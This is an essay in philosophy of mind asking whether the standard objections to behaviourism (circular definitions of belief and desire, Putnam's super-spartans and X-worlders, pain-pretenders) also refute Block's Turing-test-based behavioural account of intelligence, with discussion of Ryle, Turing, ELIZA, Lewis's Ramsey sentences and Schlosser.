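# Do the Standard Counterexamples to Behaviourism Refute a Behaviourist Account of Intelligence and Understanding?

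## What would a behaviourist account of intelligence say?

Behaviourism, in philosophy, is the view that having a mind, or being in a particular mental state, is a matter of how one behaves or would behave. On this view, a person in pain is one who winces, cries out and nurses the injured part, or who would do so in the right circumstances, and no further inner fact is needed. The view attracted many philosophers in the middle of the twentieth century, but most now think that a handful of counterexamples refuted it. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block (1981) agreed that these counterexamples refute behaviourism about pain, belief and desire, but argued that they do not refute a behaviourist account of intelligence. He then attacked that account with a counterexample of his own. Whether he was right depends on what such an account claims, which takes care to state.

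### Kinds of behaviourism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Behaviorism* distinguishes three kinds of behaviourism, none of which implies another. Methodological behaviourism holds that psychologists should study behaviour and leave out mental states, because mental states are private and science needs public evidence. John B. Watson, who coined the word "behaviorism", campaigned for this rule from 1913. Psychological behaviourism is a research programme that tries to explain what animals and people do by outside stimuli and past rewards. B. F. Skinner took it furthest. If a hungry rat gets food for pressing a lever while a light is on, it becomes more likely to press when the light next comes on, and the explanation doesn't mention what the rat thinks. Philosophical behaviourism, also called analytical or logical behaviourism, is a claim about what mental words mean. On this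 view, to say that someone believes it is raining is to say what she would do in various situations, not to report anything inside her.

Skinner held elements of all three, which is partly why they get confused. But a psychologist may measure only behaviour, as a matter of method, and still think that minds are entirely private and inner. Block's argument concerns only the philosophical claim, which is what "behaviourism" means from here on.

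Rudolf Carnap and Carl Hempel, early defenders of logical behaviourism, came to it from the philosophy of science. They held that a sentence means no more than the observations that would test it. Hempel's example, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* entry, was "Paul has a toothache". He took the sentence as shorthand for a list of observable facts, such as that Paul weeps and makes certain gestures, and that he utters the words "I have a toothache" when asked what the matter is. Carnap (1932), in *Psychology in Physical Language*, compared "Mr. A is now excited" with "This wooden support is very firm". A firm support is one whose structure lets it bear a light load without noticeable bending. An excited man is one whose body is in a state marked by fast pulse and breathing, and by agitated movements and vehement, unsatisfactory answers in response to certain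 stimuli. Carnap saw no more reason to treat excitement as a hidden power behind the bodily state than to treat firmness as one behind the wood's structure. He thought psychologists could keep their vocabulary as long as it could be translated into physical language.

Hilary Putnam (1968), in *Brains and Behavior*, wrote that behaviourism implies that talk about mental events is "translatable into talk about actual or potential overt behaviour". He also complained that nobody had ever carried out the translation.

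The word "potential" matters because, as Block remarks in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, a thing can be intelligent without ever having had the chance to show it. Behaviourists therefore speak of dispositions, which are tendencies to respond in certain ways in certain circumstances. A glass, for example, is fragile if it would shatter when struck, even while it sits unbroken on a shelf.

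A definition of intelligence has to supply a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. A necessary condition is one that a thing must meet. Fuel in the tank is necessary for an ordinary petrol car to run, though a car with fuel may still not start. A sufficient condition is one that is enough by itself. Breathing unaided is sufficient for being alive, but it isn't necessary, because people on ventilators are alive too. An objection may show that a proposed condition fails one of these requirements without showing that it fails the other.

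### Ryle on judging a performance intelligent

In *The Concept of Mind*, the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1949) attacked a picture of the mind that he traced to Descartes and named "the dogma of the Ghost in the Machine", rather than trying to translate psychology into physics. According to that picture, each person has a public life in the body and a private one in a stream of consciousness that nobody else can inspect, and words such as "clever" and "careful" describe episodes in the private one. Ryle thought this was a mistake about what kind of thing such words describe, like that of a visitor to Oxford who has seen the colleges, libraries and laboratories and then asks where the University is. If cleverness were a hidden episode, no onlooker could ever be sure of having recognised it, yet teachers, magistrates and novelists routinely judge other people's wits, mostly get it right,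 and know how to correct themselves when they do not.

Ryle agreed that one has to look beyond a single performance to judge whether it was intelligent, since an idiot, a sleepwalker or even a parrot might produce any given act by accident. But he held that the further inquiry is into "capacities, skills, habits, liabilities and bents", and "not into causes". In his examples, observers need to know only what a person did, could do and would do. When a soldier hits the bull's eye, they can tell whether it was luck or skill by considering whether he could do it again with the wind up and the target moving, whether his misses creep closer, and whether he could advise the man next to him about allowing for the wind. When a drunkard at the chessboard makes the one move that wrecks his opponent's plan, the spectators put it down to luck if most of his other moves break the rules, if he would probably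 not repeat this one in the same position, and if he could not explain what threat it met.

Ryle argued against adding an inner cause to this account. If we say that the soldier's shot was intelligent because intelligent thinking preceded it, we must then explain what made the thinking intelligent and not stupid, which is the same question we had about the shot.

Ryle also distinguished between kinds of disposition. Fragility and the habit of smoking are "single-track", meaning that they show themselves in nearly the same way each time. Pride shows itself in many kinds of action, so Jane Austen had to put the heroine of *Pride and Prejudice* in a great many situations to show her particular pride. Intelligence is like pride in this way, and it also differs from habit because each intelligent performance is partly shaped by earlier ones. Most of us walk along a pavement without minding our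 steps, but a mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark tests his footing, learns from a slip, and is still teaching himself to walk in those conditions. Ryle drew the same contrast between a child who answers multiplication problems by rote and a child who calculates the answers. The two may be indistinguishable on a single problem, so if the contrast is to rest on behaviour, it must rest on a wider range of behaviour.

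Ryle may not have been a behaviourist in the full sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* entry says cautiously that he "is thought to have argued" for the doctrine, and philosophers of his school tended to play the label down. He certainly differed from Carnap on what a disposition is. Carnap treated talk of dispositions as a stopgap until physiologists could describe the underlying bodily structure. For Ryle, to have a disposition is only to be liable to do certain things under certain conditions, not to be in any particular state. Block calls these "pure dispositions" and takes them to be what behaviourists generally mean. The difference matters because if the underlying structure were part of what "intelligent" means, whether something is intelligent would depend partly on its inner mechanism.

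### Turing's test, and how Block repairs it

Ryle left no formula for intelligence. Block develops one by taking the best-known behavioural test for intelligence and correcting its faults one by one. By "intelligent" he means, roughly, having thought or reason at all, as people do and stones do not. He does not mean more intelligent than someone else, so even a dull person counts.

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed to replace the question "Can machines think?" with a question about a game. An interrogator questions a man and a woman, both out of sight, and tries to tell from their typed answers which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing's replacement question is whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. The machine may bluff, and one of Turing's sample answers to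 an addition problem comes after a pause of about thirty seconds and is off by a hundred. He predicted that in about fifty years computers would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. Later writers, including Block, usually simplify the game. In their version, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person for a fixed time, say an hour, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which.

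The crudest definition to draw from this is the operational one, on which being intelligent is just passing the test. An operational definition identifies a property with the result of a measurement, as if temperature were just what thermometers read. The problem is that this makes the test infallible by definition. It is reasonable to ask whether a machine that passed was really intelligent, or whether one that failed was intelligent but had a faulty connection, but neither question makes sense if intelligence is just passing the test.

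If intelligence is the disposition to pass the test, we can again ask whether a machine could be intelligent and fail, or pass without being intelligent. A machine with the disposition may fail on the day, as a good marksman may miss, and one without it may pass by luck, as a drunkard may make one good chess move. Passing the test is then evidence of intelligence again, as it should be.

But the definition still depends on a human judge, and Block thinks that judges err in both directions. They can be too strict, because an intelligent machine might have a recognisably mechanical style that a sharp judge would spot every time. Asking the judge instead whether each party is as intelligent as the average human does not help. The definition would then be circular, and a judge prejudiced against mechanical styles of thought would still underrate the machine.

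Judges can also be too easily fooled, which Block regards as the more important fault. His evidence is ELIZA, a program of about two hundred lines that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966. One version imitates a psychiatrist. ELIZA searches each message for words on a ranked list and replies with a stock sentence attached to the highest-ranking word it finds. A user who types that her father is afraid of everybody gets a question about her father, because "father" ranks above "everybody". The program also turns remarks into questions by changing "you" to "I" and "me" to "you". When it finds no keyword, it returns to an earlier sentence containing "my", and if it can't do that, it uses a reply from a fixed list. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

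In 1991, at a public contest in Boston, five of ten judges classified a descendant of the program as human. Block, who was one of the referees, admits that the contest was loose, because the judges knew little about computers and the program's set topic, "whimsical conversation", made odd replies easier to excuse. The program also made obvious mistakes, such as mangling a question ending in "aren't you?" because its rules for swapping pronouns could not handle the construction. The episode shows that the result varies with how suspicious and well informed the judge is, though it does not show that ELIZA would survive an hour with a determined questioner, and Block does not say it would. It is hard to believe that whether a machine thinks should depend on who is judging it. Requiring a judge who is good at thinking does not solve the problem, because the definition would then rest on a mental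 notion, which it was meant to avoid, and even the best thinkers make mistakes.

Block's remedy is to drop the judge. He grants, for the sake of argument, that a behaviourist could specify in acceptable terms which replies are "sensible" given what has gone before, though it is very doubtful that this can be done. Intelligence, or strictly speaking conversational intelligence, is then the disposition to give a sensible sequence of verbal replies to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be".

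The last clause makes the definition cover everything an interrogator might type. Any actual conversation contains only the questions that somebody happened to think of, and a clumsy interrogator might never raise the subjects where a program breaks down. ELIZA clearly fails the definition, even though many people found the program charming. An intelligent machine with a mechanical style meets it, because its replies have to be sensible but not humanlike. The definition is in Ryle's spirit because it concerns what a system would do across an open range of circumstances and not how the system does it. Block calls it the Turing Test conception of intelligence, and it is the behavioural account that the objections have to address. He later replaces "disposition" with "capacity" to cover beings that could answer sensibly but are not disposed to.

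### Was Turing defining intelligence?

Many readers deny that Turing would have recognised the view now named after him. He saw that a machine might lose the imitation game even though it does something that deserves to be called thinking, because what it does is very different from what a person does. He called this objection "a very strong one", but answered that "we need not be troubled" by it if a machine can play satisfactorily. He therefore treated success in the game as sufficient for thinking, but did not claim that it was necessary.

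Block thinks Turing began with a definition and weakened it in this passage. The philosopher Jack Copeland, introducing the paper in *The Essential Turing* (2004), takes the passage as proof that Turing never offered a definition, because someone who allows that a thinking machine could fail the game cannot be defining thinking as success in it. Turing's own remarks favour Copeland. He writes of a "criterion" for thinking in the paper, and in a BBC discussion recorded two years later, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think* (1952), he said, "I don't want to give a definition of thinking".

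The behavioural account does not depend on Turing having endorsed it, however. According to Block, it is popular in artificial intelligence circles and has sympathisers among philosophers who have given up behaviourism about belief and desire. The passage does show that the account's supporters care most about the claim that sensible answers are sufficient for intelligence. If an intelligent being might stay silent, or fail through some oddity, they can simply withdraw the claim that such answers are necessary. It would be much more damaging to learn that something wholly without thought might answer sensibly whatever one said to it.

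### The rival views and the standard objections

Block calls the view opposed to the behavioural account "psychologism". On this view, whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the character of the internal information processing that produces it. This implies that two systems could be exactly alike in everything they do and would do, even though one is fully intelligent and the other is not intelligent at all.

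Functionalism is the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. Pain, for instance, might be the state that injury causes and that in turn causes distress, a wish for relief, and wincing. Functionalism differs from behaviourism because this role includes relations to other inner states as well as to stimuli and behaviour.

Resistance to psychologism extends well beyond declared behaviourists. Block cites Michael Dummett, who held that a Martian or robot that behaved in the ways essential to speaking a language would have as good a claim as any human to an implicit grasp of how its words have meaning, even if its internal mechanism were entirely different. Anyone who finds this view attractive has a reason to hope that the behavioural account survives the three objections that most philosophers think refuted behaviourism about other mental states.

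- **Dependence on other mental states.** Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach pointed out that what a person who wants an ice cream will do depends on what else she believes and wants, so that nobody can define the wanting by her behaviour without mentioning other mental states.
- **Perfect actors.** Putnam argued that a being could be in pain and have no disposition to show it, and a perfect pretender could have every disposition to show pain without being in any.
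- **Paralysis and brains in vats.** A paralysed person, or a brain kept alive in a vat, could be in pain without the usual dispositions to behave as people in pain do.

All three counterexamples concern pain, belief or desire. Do they refute behaviourism only about those states, or do they also refute the claim that for something to be intelligent is for it to be disposed to answer sensibly whatever anyone says to it?

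## Can behaviour define one mental state without mentioning others?

One objection to behaviourism is that how a mental state affects behaviour depends on the person's other mental states. Block considers this probably the most influential argument against behaviourism. Chisholm's *Perceiving* and a book by Geach, both published in 1957, contain versions of it. The objection uses everyday cases in which somebody has a reason not to do the expected thing, so it doesn't require strange beings.

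### From an ice cream to a circle

Block's example is the desire for an ice cream. A behaviourist might say that a person wants an ice cream if and only if she is disposed to take one when somebody offers it to her. This definition fails if she wants an ice cream but won't take the one she is offered because she thinks it is a tube of axle grease and the offer is a joke.

So the behaviourist adds a belief to the definition, and says that someone who wants an ice cream is disposed to take what she is offered if she believes it is one. But she may believe this and still refuse, because she cares more about avoiding an obligation to return the favour. A third version adds that she must have no stronger desire that she believes taking the ice cream would frustrate.

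The third version may be close to the truth, but it defines one desire in terms of beliefs and other desires, which the behaviourist must still define in terms of behaviour. Perhaps someone who believes that this is an ice cream is disposed to say "ice cream" when asked what it is, but only if she understands the question and wants to answer truthfully. Or perhaps she is disposed to take it, but only if she wants an ice cream. The first proposal brings in further mental states, each with conditions of its own, and the list has no obvious end. The second relies on the desire for an ice cream, which is what we were trying to define. Schlosser (2020), in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable*, follows the philosopher Jaegwon Kim in noting that the problem can be described as either a circle or a regress. He thinks the circle is more fundamental, because it shows that nobody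 can say what any one mental state is without referring to others.

Geach raised the problem for belief. In Ryle's example, a gardener who expects rain doesn't fetch the watering can, keeps his coat within reach and plants out more seedlings. Geach replied, in a passage quoted in Place's *Ryle's Behaviorism* (1999), that this counts as rain-expecting behaviour only if we assume that the gardener wants the garden to do well. A corrupt servant who wanted to ruin it might expect rain just as firmly and do none of these things. When Samuel Johnson did penance in the marketplace at Uttoxeter, he may have stood bareheaded waiting for a shower to fall. Nobody could recognise that as expecting rain without knowing what he wished to do.

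### Jones and his aunt

Chisholm defended the philosopher Franz Brentano's thesis that mental states are directed at objects that need not exist. Diogenes could look for an honest man even if there were none, but he could not sit in a tub unless there was one. Chisholm asked whether anyone could describe such states in language without this feature, and he chose expectation as the most promising case.

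He tried defining the expectation of an event as a bodily state that would be "fulfilled" if the event happened or "disrupted" if it didn't. Fulfilment might be what psychologists call reinforcement, and disruption might be surprise or shock. If Jones expects to meet his aunt at the railway station within twenty-five minutes, then meeting her there should fulfil his state. But he may mistake her for someone else, or mistake a stranger for her, so the definition has to mention who he takes people to be. He may also believe that the railway station is the bus terminal, in which case meeting her there may surprise him, so the definition needs a clause about his beliefs. If he isn't much concerned about her and stays only a moment, he may feel nothing whether or not he meets her. We then have to add that he looks for her, and even then a more pressing desire may take over. Each addition uses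 the kind of word that the definition was supposed to eliminate.

Including desires in the definition of belief from the start doesn't help. R. B. Braithwaite proposed, roughly, that someone believes a proposition if he would act in ways that would tend to satisfy his desires if it were true. Chisholm's counterexample was people who correctly believed that the water is deep at the foot of Niagara Falls and wished to survive a trip over the edge, but acted in a way that did not tend to satisfy that wish, presumably because they had other, false beliefs about the trip.

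Chisholm allowed that the simple expectations of infants and animals might be definable, and he claimed only "some justification" for Brentano's thesis until somebody had carried out the behaviourist's programme. A series of failed definitions does not prove that every definition must fail, but Schlosser gives a reason to expect it. A behaviourist may say that a frightened person is still disposed to say what she believes, even though she would keep quiet. This reply deals with the counterexample but leaves out how beliefs and desires combine to produce action, which is part of what makes them beliefs and desires.

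Place defends Ryle on this point by comparing belief and desire to voltage and resistance in Ohm's law. We can predict the current in a wire from both together, but not from either alone. The comparison shows that belief and desire could be dispositions even if neither produces any behaviour without the other. It helps less with defining them, because physicists can measure a voltage without first knowing a resistance, whereas Geach complained that we can't infer a belief from behaviour until we assume something about desires.

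Stout (2002), in *What you know when you know how someone behaves*, considers Gilbert Harman's charge that there is "no noncircular way to specify the relevant dispositions". Stout answers that Ryle never needed one way of behaving for each belief, just as calling a shirt pink doesn't imply that there is only one pink shirt. That seems a fair defence of Ryle, who held that mental words describe how people behave but did not promise to replace those words. A behaviourist who wants to translate mental terms into behavioural ones, as Carnap did, still has to say what the gardener's conduct and Johnson's have in common, other than that both men expected rain.

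### Defining the states all at once

Functionalists face the same interdependence, because they too characterise each mental state partly by its relations to others, but they can define all the states together. David Lewis (1966) argued in *An Argument for the Identity Theory* that a behaviourist may mention one experience in the definition of another only if he can later eliminate the mention. This requires a ranking of experiences in which the lowest have purely behavioural definitions. If mental states are inner causes, no such ranking is necessary. A whole family of states can be defined by the causes and effects that link its members to one another, to stimuli and to behaviour.

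Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, illustrated the method with a detective story. A detective announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. Y set a time bomb in the attic, X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room, and so on. His listeners have never heard these names, but they understand him because they take X, Y and Z to be whoever did these things. He could have said instead, "There are three people such that the first, the second and the third conspired..." Logicians call the second version the Ramsey sentence of the first, after Frank Ramsey. If Plum, Peacock and Mustard did these things, and no other three people fit, then X, Y and Z are Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and the listeners can learn who X is without already knowing who Y is.

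Lewis proposed to treat common sense about the mind as if it were the detective's story. We collect the platitudes that everyone knows about how mental states, stimuli and bodily responses cause one another, join them into one long sentence, and replace each mental term with a variable. For the ice cream, a toy version of the story, T, might run: the sight of an ice cream tends to cause x₂; x₁ and x₂ together tend to cause reaching for it, unless x₃ is also present. The definition is then:

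S wants an ice cream if and only if ∃x₁∃x₂∃x₃ [T(x₁, x₂, x₃) and S is in x₁].

In words, S is in the first of three inner states that are related to one another, to what S sees and to what S does as the story describes. The second state plays the role of the belief that the thing is an ice cream, and the third plays the role of a stronger desire to refuse it. The definition isn't circular, because it doesn't use the words "believe" and "desire".

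A story this short would fit many sets of states that have nothing to do with ice cream. Lewis required that only one set fit, or at least that one fit best, so he wanted all the platitudes rather than just three. He also allowed a few of them to be false. Common sense may not contain enough detail to pick out a unique set, but the charge of circularity no longer applies.

### Can a behaviourist use the same method?

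The usual view is that behaviourists cannot use a Ramsey sentence to define mental states, because it describes inner states that cause things, and Ryle's pure dispositions are not inner states. *An Argument for the Identity Theory* accordingly calls a pure disposition "a fictitious entity".

Schlosser argues that recent work on dispositions has changed the debate. Many philosophers once held that a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if struck. But a fragile glass would not break if a sorcerer stood ready to toughen it the moment anything struck it. Partly because of such examples, philosophers now often refer to a disposition's causal basis, the inner property that produces the characteristic result, such as the molecular structure of the glass. Bases can also interfere with each other. A man may be disposed to fall asleep when tired and to be wide awake after too much coffee,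 and the physical basis of the second disposition may block the effects of the first.

Schlosser proposes letting x₁, x₂ and x₃ stand for the causal bases of behavioural dispositions. The behaviourist can then use the same sentence as the functionalist without circularity. Schlosser denies that this turns behaviourism into functionalism. On his account, the two views differ over mental representations, which are inner states that carry content, as a map carries information about a town. Functionalists allow such states, while behaviourists reject them and ascribe beliefs only to the whole person.

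This is probably no longer behaviourism in the sense that concerns Block. On Lewis's definition, the states can be of any kind if they stand in the right causal relations, so they need not be representations. A functionalist who rejected representations could therefore accept Schlosser's sentence as it stands. The sentence could also be true of one being and false of another even if the two would respond alike to everything, because only one of them might have three inner states with the required relations. If wanting an ice cream requires such states, it does not consist in actual and potential behaviour.

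Other philosophers have also treated this move as a departure from behaviourism. Lewis recommended in 1966 that philosophers reinterpret supposed pure dispositions as states with causal roles, and he presented this as an improvement on behaviourism that kept what was true in it. David Armstrong took a similar line in 1968, defining a mental state as, primarily, a state "apt for bringing about a certain sort of behaviour". Godfrey-Smith, in *Materialism, Then and Now* (2020), describes Armstrong's theory as granting a good deal to behaviourism while making mental states inner causes. Schlosser's version seems to belong with these views.

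Schlosser defends the view but does not accept it. He points out that someone may intend to move to another town before she has any idea how to do it, and so without being disposed to behave in any particular way. A behaviourist could reply that she is at least disposed to say that she means to move. His other example, silent inner speech, is harder to answer, because a sentence that runs through someone's head is an event rather than a disposition, and it isn't overt behaviour either.

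### If intelligence is made of beliefs and desires

Block sets out an argument, which he credits to the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker, that would extend the objection about ice creams to the behavioural account of intelligence, even though that account mentions only remarks and sensible replies. Intelligence may be a second-order property, meaning the property of having other properties that meet some condition. A firm is solvent, for example, if it has assets and debts that stand in a certain relation. Shoemaker suggests that to be intelligent is to have beliefs, desires and other such states that change in certain ways in response to one another and to what the senses take in. If behaviourists are wrong about what beliefs and desires are, a behavioural account of intelligence that relies on those states will be wrong too.

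Block thinks this refutes one plausible behaviourist view, but he gives several reasons why a behaviourist need not hold it. The second-order analysis is most plausible if beliefs and desires cause changes in one another, but the pure dispositions that behaviourists have in mind play no causal roles in any straightforward sense. A behaviourist should therefore find the analysis unsatisfactory, "even if it is the right analysis of intelligence". Block adds that the account drawn from Turing's test is a natural one for behaviourists, since it comes from repairing a familiar operational definition, and that it can escape the standard objections. Refuting a different behaviourist view does not refute this account.

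The last of these reasons is good, but the first is weak because it explains why behaviourists would not adopt Shoemaker's analysis but gives no one else grounds to reject it, as Block's concession shows. The first reason also depends on Ryle's claim that dispositions are not causes, which Place thinks is a mistake. If a window pane had not been brittle, the stone that hit it would not have broken it, and that is an ordinary reason to count the brittleness among the causes. A behaviourist who agrees with Place can accept that beliefs cause other beliefs, and then has no special reason to reject the second-order analysis.

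A better reply grants Shoemaker's analysis and questions what follows from it. The cases of the gardener and Johnson show that behaviour does not settle which beliefs and desires a person has unless we make assumptions about the others, but it might still settle whether he has any. Johnson's standing in the rain is compatible with many combinations of belief and desire, but every combination that Geach considers belongs to somebody who thinks. Weighing a sealed crate can tell us that there is something in it without telling us what. In the same way, sensible answers to any possible remark might guarantee that the speaker has beliefs and desires that interact in the right way, even though no single belief has a behavioural definition. Whether they do depends on whether some mixture of states without intelligence could produce the same answers, and the Chisholm–Geach objection does not describe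 such a mixture.

### Does "sensible" bring the mind back in?

Block grants that the behaviourist can define "sensible" in terms a behaviourist would accept, and calls this "an enormous concession". Chisholm would probably have refused to make it. He warned that phrases such as "behave appropriately to" are mental terms although they sound behaviourist, and "reply sensibly to" looks like another. Whether a reply is sensible depends on what the words mean, and Chisholm argued that words have meanings only because people use them to express what they believe, know or perceive.

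Chisholm's example was a definition of Carnap's, on which the meaning of a word for a speaker is roughly the condition a thing must satisfy for him to be willing to apply the word to it. Suppose Karl, who speaks German, sees a fox, takes it for a dog, and says yes when someone asks "Hund?" The definition then implies that the fox satisfies the condition for being what Karl means by "Hund". Counting only what Karl would say more often than not doesn't solve the problem. If this is the one fox he ever meets, the definition implies that it is not what he means by "Fuchs". The obvious repair is to say that Karl must believe that the thing satisfies the condition, but then belief is part of the definition of meaning. Chisholm reports that Carnap later conceded that an account of what words designate needs the notion of belief.

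How much this matters depends on what the behaviourist wants. In notes for a course at MIT, Byrne distinguishes physical behaviour, which consists of bodily movements and sounds, from agential behaviour, which consists of things people do, such as answering a question or refusing an offer. He says that Ryle meant agential behaviour. A follower of Ryle can use "sensible" because he isn't trying to describe people in the language of physics. Someone who hoped to translate "intelligent" into physical language has failed if "sensible" cannot be translated, and Chisholm's argument gives strong grounds for thinking that it can't.

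But this circle differs from the one in the ice-cream case, where the definition of a woman's desire mentioned her own beliefs. The definition of intelligence mentions, at most, the beliefs and purposes of the people whose use of English gives the words their meaning. Two systems that would make the same replies to the same remarks would be equally sensible, whatever went on inside them, so the account still conflicts with psychologism. The behaviourist only has to judge replies against the conversation so far, as Block's definition does. If "sensible" meant "reasonable given what the speaker really believes", the definition would again mention the speaker's own mental states, and the original objection would apply.

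### A behaviourist about intelligence alone

Even so, Block admits that there is "something odd" about accepting a behavioural account of intelligence while rejecting behaviourism about belief and desire. He thinks the philosopher Daniel Dennett comes close to this combination, though Dennett's doubts about whether many such states really exist complicate the matter. Block says the computer scientists of the time didn't notice the oddness because they wanted machines that could reason and solve problems, and had no interest in making them believe, desire or feel.

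One can coherently be a behaviourist about only some mental states. Alston points out in *Dispositions and Occurrences* that Ryle himself did not offer dispositional analyses of all mental terms, and that words for feelings and sensations are the most obvious exceptions. *An Argument for the Identity Theory* notes that any theory of mind and body is compatible with a dispositional analysis of states other than experiences. But intelligence and belief are harder to separate than belief and pain. Reasoning at least typically involves moving from some beliefs to others, so it is hard to see how something could think or reason without believing anything.

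A behaviourist about intelligence can accept this connection and say that sensible answers guarantee that a system has some beliefs, without fixing which ones. This is consistent, but the behaviourist must explain why the guarantee holds. The obvious explanation is that only a system with suitably organised inner states could keep giving sensible answers whatever anyone said to it. Block argues in a note that this kind of explanation would count against the behaviourist, because if intelligence requires a certain cognitive structure, and that structure brings with it the capacity to answer sensibly, then we should identify intelligence with the structure rather than the capacity. A behaviourist who says that intelligence just is a way of responding has to hold that anything that could respond in that way would be intelligent, whatever its internal workings.

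## What do people who hide or feign pain show?

A woman who refuses an ice cream to avoid owing a favour would probably accept one on another day. In "Brains and Behavior", which he read to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in December 1961, Putnam imagined people who always have a reason to hide their pain. Pain is a harder example for a critic of behaviourism to use than wanting an ice cream, because wincing and crying out seem to depend much less on what else a person wants.

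By 1961 hardly any behaviourist still hoped to translate talk of pain into talk of behaviour. Putnam's target was the weaker claim they had retreated to, that some statements about behaviour follow from "X is in pain" because of what "pain" means. *Some objections to behaviorism* (Speaks 2006) illustrates the difference between evidence and this kind of link. Smoke coming out of a house is good evidence of a fire, but there could be smoke without a fire. If John is a bachelor, however, he cannot be married. Behaviourists need pain and behaviour to be linked in the second way. Imaginary cases can therefore count against them, which would not be so if they claimed only that people in pain usually behave in certain ways.

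### Pain and polio

Putnam compared pain to a disease that doctors know at first only by its symptoms. After researchers traced polio to a virus, doctors said that some patients with all the symptoms but not the virus had never had polio. If researchers found that a virus normally causes multiple sclerosis, they might also find a few people with the symptoms but not the disease, and others in whom the virus produced different symptoms. So "multiple sclerosis" means something like the disease that normally produces certain symptoms, rather than the symptoms themselves.

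Some philosophers would say instead that "polio" once meant the symptoms, and that its meaning changed when doctors adopted the virus as their criterion. Putnam thought this badly misinterpreted what doctors had said earlier. If these philosophers were right, doctors who believed that a virus caused polio would have been wrong, because some of the cases the word then covered had other causes. A doctor who suspected that a patient with every textbook symptom did not have polio would have been contradicting himself.

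On this model, pain is the usual cause of groans and winces but does not consist of them. We may need groans and winces to teach one another the word "pain", but it doesn't follow that pain is impossible in a world without them. Similarly, we could identify multiple sclerosis by its symptoms in our world and describe a colder world in which it never produced them.

Putnam acknowledged that, unlike polio, a severe pain is something a man can't have without knowing it. A behaviourist might take this to show that a sincere report of pain guarantees the pain. Putnam replied that this would help the behaviourist only if sincerity were itself a matter of overt behaviour. He also explained the difference more simply. Someone who can't tell his situation from one in which he is in pain is in pain, whereas someone who can't tell his situation from one with a pink elephant in it may be hallucinating.

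Comparing pain to polio doesn't refute behaviourism by itself. A follower of Ryle, who denies that mental states are hidden causes of behaviour, will say that "pain" is not a word like "polio". Putnam needed cases in which pain occurs without pain behaviour, or the behaviour without pain, so he turned to science fiction.

### Super-spartans and X-worlders

The super-spartans are a community whose adults have learned to suppress every involuntary sign of pain. They feel pain and dislike it as much as we do, but for ideological reasons they never wince, scream, sob, clench their fists or sweat. They may admit in a pleasant, even voice that they are in agony, and they say that behaving like this takes great willpower.

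A behaviourist can point to three connections that Speaks lists as still intact: the super-spartans report their pains, their young children still cry, and their pains have the usual causes. Putnam went on to remove all three from the example.

Putnam supposed that after millions of years the children are born already speaking the language, knowing the multiplication table and believing that one must not show pain. Nobody in the species now has an untrained response to pain. They may have an untrained desire to scream, but a desire isn't behaviour. Putnam thought it absurd to say that such people could not feel pain, and to show this he imagined that we convert one of them to our way of thinking. The convert begins to groan as we do and tells us that his pains are no worse than before, or even that expressing them makes them milder. A behaviourist who takes this as proof that the whole species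 can feel pain seems to imply that it would have been improper to say so if this one man had never lived.

The causes of pain are even easier to change. Perhaps these people feel pain only near a magnetic field that does no detectable damage to their bodies.

The X-worlders do not give even calm reports of pain. They have been super-spartans for so long that they pretend not to know the word "pain" or what it refers to. One of them may think to himself that his pain is intolerable, that he will scream if it lasts another minute, and that screaming would disgrace his family, but nobody who watches or listens to him will learn anything about his pain.

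Putnam concluded that no statement about behaviour follows from "X has a pain", even if we add "normally" or "probably". His example needed a whole species because, if only a single stoic hid his pain, people in pain would still normally show it, whereas in the X-world nobody ever does. Pain leads to behaviour only in the context of a person's beliefs, desires and ideals, so Chisholm and Geach's point about belief and desire also holds for a sensation.

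### Could anyone find out?

The X-worlders behave exactly like people who don't know what pain is. A behaviourist may therefore object that no test could tell the two apart, and that an untestable hypothesis is meaningless or at least absurd, like the idea that everything doubled in size last night. Putnam pointed out that even the doubling would have consequences. If the speed of light had not doubled too, for instance, light would seem to travel half as fast this morning. Overt behaviour doesn't distinguish the X-worlders from people who don't know what pain is, but we could also examine their brains.

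He conceded that finding the electrical "spike" that accompanies pain in human brains would not be enough, since the X-worlders may not be built as we are and a spike could have almost any cause. So he supposed that scientists discover "V-waves" coming from human brains. A fairly simple code turns these waves into English sentences, which match what the human subjects are thinking. If waves from the X-worlders' brains also decode into coherent English, including complaints about pain, this can't be chance, and the only likely explanation is that the X-worlders are thinking these things. Astronomers reason the same way when they conclude from spectral lines in sunlight that the sun contains cadmium. Nobody has heated cadmium on the sun to check that it produces the same lines there, but the usual laws of physics explain everything else that reaches us from the sun.

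The X-worlders might be sending out false V-waves to amuse themselves. Putnam replied that anyone who suggests this must explain how they do it, especially if their brains otherwise work just like ours. But he accepted that later evidence could give us good reason to doubt that the X-worlders were in pain at all. We might, for example, discover "W-waves" that come only from X-worlders and decode into gloating about how the V-waves have fooled us. He was therefore not making it true by definition that anyone whose brain is in the same state as a sufferer's is in pain.

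Putnam seems right about what would count as evidence. We could check the code only against what people say they are thinking, so the evidence depends on human behaviour at some point. Our evidence about cadmium on the sun depends in the same way on laboratory samples of cadmium, yet nobody concludes that "cadmium on the sun" is a way of talking about laboratories. McGinn similarly argues in *Behaviorism Re-Refuted* that psychologists only happen to rely on behaviour, since they could have built their science on electrical recordings if brain waves had been easier to read.

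A behaviourist could say that the X-worlders do show their pain, by counting the V-waves as behaviour. "Behaviour" would then include whatever a brain gives off while it works, and he would no longer be claiming that a person's outward conduct settles what is in her mind.

### People who feign pain

If the X-worlders are possible, the dispositions that behaviourists associate with pain are not necessary for it. To show that they are not sufficient either, a critic needs an example of people who have these dispositions but feel no pain. Block says that perfect pain-pretenders, who are disposed to groan and limp just as people in pain are, are an exactly analogous example. Pain combined with ordinary preferences leads to pain behaviour, but so does an overwhelming desire to appear to be in pain when one isn't.

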